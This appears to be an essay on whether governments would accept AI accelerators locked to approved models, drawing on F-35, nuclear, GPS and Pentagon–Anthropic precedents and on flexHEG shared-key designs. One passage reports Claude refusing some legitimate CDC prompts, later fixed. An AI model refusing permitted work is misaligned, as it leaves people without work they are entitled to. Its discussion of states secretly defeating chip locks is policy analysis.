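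These denials came from the seller and from governments that had already chosen the aircraft, but TWZ found no evidence against them. They don't rule out ordinary dependence on other countries, since Vansina mentioned that spare parts circulate among the user countries. The Swiss statement is the most useful for judging an allowlist, because the ministry evidently thought Swiss voters would object to needing foreign consent. A state with allowlisted chips could not assure its voters that it didn't need such consent.

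Most F-35 buyers have stayed with the aircraft. Denmark decided in October 2025 to buy 16 more, although President Trump had refused that year to rule out taking Greenland, a Danish territory, by force. Lockheed Martin presented Germany with its first F-35 on 18 September 2026 (Großwald, 2026, *Germany Is Presented With Its First F-35A at Fort Worth*). Germany might order more, because its joint project with France for a future European fighter had collapsed by June (Sprenger, 2026, *After FCAS demise, Germany’s options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*).

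Other governments hesitated. Canada agreed in 2023 to buy 88 F-35s but began reconsidering in March 2025, when it had committed money for only 16. By August its defence officials were arguing strongly for all 88 (Fortune, 2025). Portugal's defence minister said in March 2025 that the predictability of allies was "a factor to be reckoned with". Portugal was still comparing the F-35 with European rivals in October 2026, according to *U.S. Makes F-35 Push As Portugal Weighs F-16 Replacement* (Newdick, 2026). Spain had not ordered any F-35s when it dropped the jet in favour of European options in August 2025.

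Buyers received a stealth fighter that no European company could match, and many also received work for their own companies. European firms make parts, assemble aircraft in Italy and maintain them, while the United States keeps the core source code and mission systems, according to China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026). The outlet has an interest in making Europe look dependent, but the arrangement it describes is well known. Britain and Australia, for example, prepare their mission data in a laboratory at an American air base in Florida.

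In 2019, the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, and kept the jets that Turkey had already paid for. Turkey is the only partner it has forced out. In July, McIntyre (2026) reported in *Can Turkey finally be trusted with America's premier fighter jet?* that Trump might lift the ban. The United States did not need a kill switch to punish Turkey, because it could withhold the jets before delivery.

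### Nuclear cooperation and forbidden uses

Nuclear trade is the closest case of buyers accepting limits on what they may do. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, a state needs an agreement with the United States before it can import American reactors or fuel. The state normally promises not to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material, or material produced in American-supplied reactors, without American consent. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, so either can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb.

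The UAE went further than this. An ordinary consent right lets a state ask the supplier for permission, but in an agreement that took effect in December 2009, the UAE promised not to have any enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory, even if the equipment and uranium came from somewhere else.

In return, the UAE could build a nuclear industry with American support. That same month, a South Korean consortium won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four reactors at Barakah. Their design contained American technology, so exporting it required American approval. The last reactor began commercial operation in 2024, and the four can supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The agreement also lets the UAE send used fuel to France or Britain for reprocessing, and if Washington gives another Middle Eastern state a better deal, the UAE can ask for talks on matching it.

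Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material. If the UAE broke the agreement, the United States could stop cooperating and demand the return of what it had supplied. Neither step would switch off a reactor, which typically runs about 18 months between refuellings. In a similar dispute, India had time to find another supplier. After India's nuclear test in 1974 and a stricter American law in 1978, the United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tarapur power station, and France took over in the early 1980s.

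The UAE gave up little when it made its promise. It had no enrichment industry, had already announced in 2008 that it would do without one, and could buy fuel abroad. States with larger nuclear ambitions have been harder to persuade. Saudi Arabia long resisted making the same promise. South Korea, which builds reactors for export, spent years asking for more freedom to enrich and reprocess, and in November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to both.

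The UAE's example therefore suggests that a government might accept a chip that blocked a few narrow uses it never wanted, but not that it would accept an allowlist. Japan's 1988 agreement with the United States is a more promising precedent, because the United States consented in advance to decades of reprocessing at named plants. A key holder could similarly approve a whole family of models and let a state adapt them freely, although the chip would have to recognise them by something other than a hash.

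### Why Europe built Galileo

The American military owns the Global Positioning System (GPS) and provides a free civilian signal. Until May 2000 it deliberately degraded that signal, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. It reserved an accurate, encrypted signal for its own forces and for allies that had American keys. The military could degrade the civilian signal for everyone at once, but it could not tell what any particular receiver was being used for.

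The European Commission proposed Galileo, a European satellite navigation system under civilian control, in February 1999. It did not want European transport to depend on a foreign military, and it also hoped to create jobs and a space industry. President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in GPS's civilian signal in 2000, but European ministers still objected to American control of the signal and approved Galileo's development in 2002. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would be unable to add such errors, but by then Europe had decided to pay for all of Galileo from public funds.

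The United States at first opposed Galileo. It feared that Galileo's signals would overlap with its military ones, and that American forces would then be unable to jam an enemy's use of Galileo without harming their own navigation. A 2004 agreement settled which signals each side would use.

Independence from GPS was slow and expensive. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, almost 18 years after it was proposed, and the EU budgeted about €10 billion for satellite navigation between 2007 and 2020. Europe still uses GPS as well. Most modern phones use both systems, so when Galileo failed for six days in July 2019, their users could carry on with GPS. Galileo is therefore a hedge, as a backup supply of accelerators would be, but few buyers of AI chips could afford such a project alone. A joint project protects only the states that remain in it. Britain helped pay for Galileo but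 lost access to its encrypted government signal after leaving the EU.

### The Pentagon rejects a supplier's limits

In 2026 the US government was a buyer of AI whose supplier restricted its use. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, used Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In return for accepting these terms, the Department got a model that Secretary Pete Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

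Anthropic could not enforce these limits through the software. The California court found it undisputed that the company could not see the Department's prompts. It was also undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department or its contractor had installed it. A new version had to replace the old one completely, after the Department and outside cloud companies had tested it. On this evidence, Anthropic had far less control than the key holder of an allowlisted chip would have.

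The Department still found the limits unacceptable. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department, and gave it until 27 February to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and the government then declared it a supply chain risk. On 6 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

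Part of the dispute concerned emergencies. Under Secretary Emil Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But an allowlist would make the kind of call Michael objected to unavoidable.

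In an earlier incident, in 2025, well-meant limits built into Claude interfered with legitimate work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice.

Two courts reached different conclusions about the government's response. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Just after formally designating Anthropic a risk, officials had told the company it was "very close" to a deal, and they later discussed its new Mythos model with it. Lin also said that the Department was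 free to choose another vendor.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the ruling. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The judges answered that the company shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and that the Department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

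The two courts applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", whereas the appeals court read its law to cover "any person" who might manipulate a product and deny its function. The appeals court took "deny" to mean simply declining to grant or allow something, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

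Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat an allowlist held by a foreign party as a supply chain risk even if the key holder had never refused a model. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a vendor able to withhold or condition access to critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute supported the US government, but a Malaysian or German official could use the same argument against an American key holder.

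The ruling may be overturned. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. A reversal would limit what the government may do to such a supplier, but it would not change how the Department reacted. The Department was able to refuse because it had other vendors. It is also unusually powerful, and Lin's findings suggest that anger at the company played a large part in its reaction.

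### How close these cases come to a model allowlist

| Case | What the supplier can restrict | How it enforces the limit | What the buyer got | What the buyer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 | Software, mission data and parts | Delays or withholds them | A stealth fighter, often with work for local firms | Most stayed, some hesitated |
| UAE nuclear agreement | Enrichment and reprocessing | Inspections, and the threat to end cooperation | Reactors that supply a quarter of its electricity | Stayed |
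| GPS | Accuracy, and access to the military signal | Changes the signal or withholds keys | Free navigation | Europe hedged with Galileo |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Two military uses | Contract terms | A highly capable AI model | Left |
| Model allowlist | Every unapproved model | The chip refuses to run it | Advanced accelerators | No known sale |

The buyers that stayed could not easily find an equivalent elsewhere, and neither can most states that want Nvidia's best chips. These buyers also did not need the supplier's approval for everyday use. Denmark does not ask Washington to approve each flight, and the UAE can sell its nuclear electricity to anyone. The purchases are therefore good evidence that states will depend on a foreign supplier, but much weaker evidence that they will accept needing its permission for everyday use.

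AI chips also have far more uses than a fighter or a reactor. In 2009 the UAE could work out fairly well what it was giving up. A state that accepted an allowlist would not know which models its hospitals, tax office and army might want in five years, so it could not estimate how much a refusal would harm it. Limits on a general-purpose tool also take a lot of work to check. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of investigating every possible use of Claude by every major contractor.

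An allowlist would also have to change much more often to keep up with new models, whereas the UAE agreement has restricted the same two activities since 2009. At the hearing in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today" (quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). A buyer that was happy with the first list would have to keep trusting the key holder to update it. If the list expired, the buyer couldn't keep running an old model while it looked for a replacement, as the Pentagon could with Claude.

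A refusal could also take effect at once, whereas an F-35 fleet without parts declines over months and a reactor can run until its fuel is spent. Connected services are closer to an allowlist in this respect. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces reported that Starshield, a military satellite service derived from SpaceX's Starlink, had stopped working properly above about 160 kilometres per hour. Ukraine kept its terminals, but the limit disrupted its fast drones in the middle of a war. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the US government decided such limits, but reports disagreed about who had ordered this one, according to Marinero's *The F-35's Software Dependencies*.

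## Could shared control make such chips acceptable?

The main answer to the sovereignty objection is to have several governments share the decision, so that no single foreign party controls it. Each government would hold a signing key, and a chip would accept a new rule or model only if enough of them had signed. This would protect a buyer in a dispute with Washington alone, but the buyer would not have the final say, and the chip's maker could still refuse to sell it the next generation. No government has publicly offered or requested a chip on these terms, so the evidence comes from designs and arithmetic rather than buyers' decisions.

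### How a flexHEG would work

The most developed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part series for ARIA, a British government research agency.

The manufacturer would seal the accelerator and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tried to open it, a detection circuit would wipe the chip's secret keys, so the chip could no longer sign credible reports. The circuit could also ruin the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses. The detection circuit would be separate from the other electronics, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

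The enclosure would also hold a guarantee processor, a smaller second computer between the accelerator and the outside world. All data and instructions would pass through it. It could count the calculations that went into a model, sign a report about them, or block an operation.

The guarantee processor's firmware would contain the rules. During assembly, the manufacturer would store the public keys of whoever may change those rules. That could be the chip's owner, one government, or a quorum of states (a minimum number that must agree).

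Suppose a state-owned data centre has flexHEG chips whose rules include a model allowlist, and it wants to run a new model. It submits the model to the key holders, who test it and vote on whether to add it to the list. If enough of them sign an update adding the model, the data centre installs the update, and the guarantee processor checks the signatures and allows the model to run on the accelerator. If too few sign, the old rules stay in force until they expire.

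An allowlist is only one possible rule, and the designers don't emphasise it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the series, mentions approved models mainly as a way to prevent malicious use of chips in risky places. Many of its other examples are rules for very large training runs, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model. Under such a limit, a hospital could still adapt an existing model to its own records, so most buyers would give up far less sovereignty than under an allowlist.

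### How many can approve, and how many can block

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme every key holder must sign each change. They also consider voting, in which *k* of *n* holders must sign. If *b* holders refuse, *n* − *b* can still sign, and a model fails when that number is smaller than *k*. The smallest number of refusals that blocks a model is therefore:

*b* = *n* − *k* + 1

If *k* of the *n* holders must approve a model, *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it by refusing. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, but that would leave *k* willing holders, which is enough to approve. For a given *n*, raising *k* by one makes a bad model harder to approve, but it also reduces by one the number of holders needed to block a good model.

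| Rule | Can approve | Can block | A key holder that wants its own model approved | A key holder that fears another's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | Must persuade two of the other four | Needs two allies to block it |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | Must persuade three of the other four | Needs one ally to block it |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | Must persuade all four | Can block it alone |

The threshold makes a large difference even when most holders are well disposed. Suppose each of the other four has an 80% chance of approving a harmless medical model, and they decide independently. A key holder that wants the model has a 97% chance of getting it approved if three of the five must agree, 82% if four must, and 41% if all five must. The same state might still insist on unanimity if it cared more about blocking a rival's military model than about running its own medical one.

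Governments don't decide independently, though. If the United States and two close allies held three of the five keys, a 3-of-5 rule would let them approve or block any model, and a buyer would be little better off than with a single American key. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the three would need one other keyholder's agreement to approve a model, but any two of them could still block one. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could write a rule that looks neutral but slows down the chips or models that one particular state mainly uses, so they expect major states to demand a veto.

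The effect of a veto depends on what the signatures authorize. Aarne and Petrie mostly discuss new restrictions, where a veto protects users because one holder can block a ban that the others want. If signatures are instead needed to add a model to an allowlist, one holder can keep that model off everyone's chips. A buyer could therefore welcome a unanimity rule for new restrictions but find it intolerable for new models.

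Petrie and colleagues mention licences that are valid with a signature from any one of several governments. For a buyer, this is the best form of shared control. If five governments could sign, all five would have to refuse before a model was blocked, so a Malaysian ministry that Washington turned down could apply to Beijing or Brussels. But the most lenient government would then set the standard for everyone, leaving little of the outside control that the chip was supposed to provide.

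The voting rule also determines how well the system withstands stolen or lost keys. Under a 5-of-5 rule, a thief would need all five keys to approve a model, but losing one key without a backup would end all approvals. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a thief would need only three keys, but the system could survive losing two.

### What happens when nobody signs

What happens when an update isn't signed matters as much as how many signatures it needs. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, each update lasts for a limited time, such as three months, after which the chip locks. This fail-closed design ensures that everyone adopts new rules and security repairs, but it also lets key holders shut down chips by doing nothing. Under a 5-of-5 rule, where all five key holders must sign, one government could stop every chip in the system by withholding its next signature. Aarne and Petrie point to an especially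 dangerous case, in which a state secretly defeats the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's.

Permanent approvals have the opposite fault, because a model could stay on the list after it proved dangerous. Petrie and colleagues warn that nobody may know how dangerous a model is until long after its release. If approvals were irrevocable, the model would stay on the list even if all five governments wanted to remove it. If the governments could instead withdraw a model by the same vote that approved it, any two of them could still block its removal under the 4 of 5 rule that the table assumes.

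| Situation | Approvals expire | Approvals last until four holders withdraw them |
|---|---|---|
| Two holders oppose a new model | It never runs | It never runs |
| Three holders decide that an approved model is dangerous | It lapses, because renewal needs four | It stays, because withdrawal needs four |
| The holders stop cooperating | Every chip stops | Approved models keep running, but no new ones can start |

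The bottom row is probably the most important for a buyer that depends on the chips. If relations between the United States and China broke down over something unrelated to the buyer, the buyer's tax office could shut down.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a lower threshold for keeping old rules than for adopting new ones. Suppose approving a new model takes four signatures out of five, but extending the existing list takes only three. If two governments withdrew, the other three could keep every approved model running by extending the list three months at a time, but they could not add new models on their own.

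However, a low threshold for extensions makes cheating easier. Governments could agree on stricter rules for everybody, then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for their own data centres. A possible remedy is to keep each government's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and does not issue two that conflict. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research.

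The proposal that would help buyers most is a "baseline ruleset", a permanent set of minimum permissions to which a chip reverts when its current permission lapses. Small clusters of chips could still run anything, and larger ones could still run certain models that the key holders had permanently declared safe. A ministry could then keep running its existing services whatever the key holders did. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline later, and Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be too difficult to include in early versions of the technology.

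### States without a key of their own

Most buyers would not get their own key. Aarne and Petrie assume that a small group of major states or blocs would hold the keys, because a larger group would take longer to agree, and suggest that smaller states share one. If forty states shared a key and voted by majority, Malaysia would have to win over twenty others before their bloc signed, and then persuade enough of the other key holders. If all five key holders had to sign, the bloc would have the same veto as the United States, but if only three had to, the other four could outvote it every time.

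Such states might accept the list anyway to get the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large numbers of advanced chips only to states whose AI safeguards an international agency had found satisfactory. The agreement would need the active support of only a few chip-supplying countries. Other states would have a strong incentive to join, because chips go out of date too quickly for them to rely on a stockpile for long.

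Belfield concedes that critics could object that the plan unfairly allows some a dangerous capability and denies it to others, as they do with the nuclear treaty, and that the UAE or Saudi Arabia might resent this. The plan gives states without a seat a reason to comply, but not to regard the list as legitimate. A state that complied only because it had no other source of chips would leave as soon as it found one.

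*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes giving such states a larger role through regional attestation authorities under bodies such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or the South American trade bloc Mercosur. The authorities would check the chips' signed reports, settle disputes and adapt standards to local law. Small countries could pool their experts, much as they already share regional registries for internet addresses. Several governments would have to authorise any enforcement, and the rules would lapse unless governments renewed them. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some functions instead of stopping immediately.

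For Malaysia, this could mean sending reports about its data centres to an ASEAN office instead of the US Department of Commerce. That would answer part of the privacy objection, but an office that checks compliance doesn't decide the rules unless it also holds a key. The paper warns of building a system that the Global South "can use but cannot govern". The rules it proposes to start with would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered machines and require regular check-ins, without limiting which models anyone may build or deploy. It therefore makes a case for regional monitoring, not for a regional allowlist. It also cites Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, who observed in 2024 that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries.

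### Proof without a lock

A chip could also report what it had done and leave the response to governments. In Aarne and Petrie's version, the owner would always know what others were asking it to prove and could refuse. Other governments might then impose sanctions or stop selling it chips, but the chips it already had would keep working. This preserves the main advantage of legal limits over a lock, which is that a government can break a rule in an emergency and answer for it afterwards.

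Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance without enforcing it:

- security features in the chips
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of intelligence agencies

A buyer that distrusts the chip's maker might prefer external devices and sensors, because both sides could vet them and some versions would fit accelerators the buyer already owns. The devices and sensors still need a lot of research. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they depend on how loyal the staff are and how well they can lie.

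Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement based on reports might also last longer than one based on locks. They use a simple model of two rival powers. The value of keeping the agreement is 1, and the value of winning an AI race is *W*. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both is *c*, and the chance that the first to break the agreement goes on to win is *q*. Neither side gains by breaking it as long as:

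*W* × (1 − *c*) × *q* < 1

With their assumptions of *W* = 1.5 and *c* = 10%, the agreement holds if *q* is below 74%. If both sides only exchange reports, each can react soon after the other cheats, so *q* stays near 50%. The left side is then 0.675, and neither gains by cheating. But if one side secretly defeats its locks while its rival's chips remain locked, *q* might rise to, say, 80%, which would raise the left side to 1.08 and make cheating worthwhile.

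The result depends heavily on inputs that are guesses. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the agreement holds only while *q* is below 56%. The model also leaves out countries that could never win such a race. They would worry about what would happen to them if the great powers fell out. A state with locked chips would then have to wait for signatures, whereas a state whose chips only sent reports could stop sending them and keep using the chips.

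The main argument for a lock is that reports cannot stop a smuggler, or a government willing to accept the punishment. The argument is strongest for a few extremely dangerous uses.

### If the United States locked its own chips too

Buyers might object less to a restriction that also applied to the seller. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner places its chips under a rule for a fixed period, cannot undo it early, and can prove this to others. Two countries could each agree to make such a commitment if the other did. They could take turns committing a small share of their chips, so that neither had to rely heavily on the other's good faith. Each could also promise to renew well before its commitment expired, so that the other would have some warning if no renewal was coming.

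This addresses the sovereignty objection better than any voting scheme, because each state restricts itself and is free again when the period ends. States restrict themselves whenever they sign a treaty, as the UAE did when it promised not to enrich uranium.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power by withholding licences. They don't expect anyone to use it regularly. It is meant to give a country that was falling behind some leverage to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. But the United States would have to let a foreign government stop American data centres. After the Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic's two contractual limits, it is hard to imagine Washington agreeing unless it were extremely alarmed about AI.

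A rule that covered only new chips could also restrict newcomers more than states that already own many. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development, counting from when a manufacturer started work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States had 10 million unlocked accelerators and added 2 million locked ones, while a newcomer bought its first 100,000, all locked. The rule would cover 17% of the American stock and all of the newcomer's. A fair agreement would have to include older chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest a census of them, with inspections and some refitting.

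The right to leave would also be unequal. Unlike an importer, a state that makes its own accelerators can withdraw from an agreement by building unrestricted ones, though this would take time and others would probably notice. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make the chips alone, which would narrow the gap but require the leading producers to give up an advantage.

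### Who designs, inspects and supplies the chip

Five governments that share the keys may still depend on one company to build a chip that checks those keys correctly. Aarne and Petrie consider having international experts review an existing commercial design, or having rival states develop a new one together and justify every choice to each other. Joint development would take longer, but would make it harder to hide a subtle weakness in the design.

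If the rivals could not work together, each bloc might supply its own guarantee processor. Both would process the same data, and the chip would lock if their answers differed. A country outside both blocs could trust the result as long as it believed the blocs weren't colluding. As a rough illustration, the duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Neither bloc could secretly let a forbidden model through on its own, but either could lock everybody's chips by building its processor to give a wrong answer on a chosen date.

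Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each major bloc in the factories and extensive tests on about one finished device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, but inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering, which is often hard in a chip. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute devices to customers at random, which would help small buyers in particular because a saboteur could not steer a bad batch towards one country. But a country with no representative in the factory would have to trust the countries that had one.

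None of these arrangements would force a company to keep supplying a buyer. Petrie and Aarne note that firmware changes would probably need substantial help from chip designers, who sign the firmware. A quorum could approve a new rule for the guarantee processor, but it could not make Nvidia fix a fault in the accelerator's own firmware. Other companies might be able to build the guarantee processor into a replacement network card, which would reduce Nvidia's control over that processor but not over the accelerator.

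Withholding new chips is an even simpler way to apply pressure. The United States could stop exports, as it did with the H20, even to a country whose model all five key holders had approved. A treaty could promise continued supply, and buyers could demand spare parts and a baseline ruleset in advance. But a government can break these legal promises, and shared control would leave the buyer dependent on them.

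### Technical readiness and the sovereignty problem

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari rated physical inspection "currently deployable", but FlexHEG reports and hardware off-switches still needed research and development. Control that requires several parties' signatures, the basis of the quorum idea, was rated "speculative" and had no prototype. Nobody had settled how to manage the keys, who would choose the signatories, or what should happen if a signatory didn't respond.

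CNAS expects controls built into chips to take years to develop. Ansari cites an estimate that they would then need about four more years to become widespread. By then, more countries may be producing chips, and buyers who dislike the terms may be able to buy elsewhere.

Good engineering might advance the technology, but Ansari thinks it could not remove the political objections by itself. Ansari sees approval by all or most of a group of governments as one possible response to the sovereignty problem, but notes that nobody has put a detailed design into practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for a shared AI authority, works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

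Most researchers who compare enforcement plans have not studied whether states would accept shared control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches, and four require an authority's approval before certain training runs. The paper assesses only technical feasibility and explicitly leaves out sovereignty.

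Ansari expects chip-importing states to resist the leverage that enforcement in hardware would give the few states that produce chips. Ansari adds that states would see fully automatic compliance checks on the chip as a violation of their sovereignty, and attributes this point to Petrie and colleagues. They wrote, more cautiously, that a binding, internationally agreed set of rules, not automatic checks, "could be perceived as violating states' sovereignty". Their doubts about automatic checks were technical, and they cited no government, survey or negotiation for the remark about sovereignty. The remark is a prediction by the designers of shared control about rules that states would have agreed on together, not rules that one foreign government had imposed.
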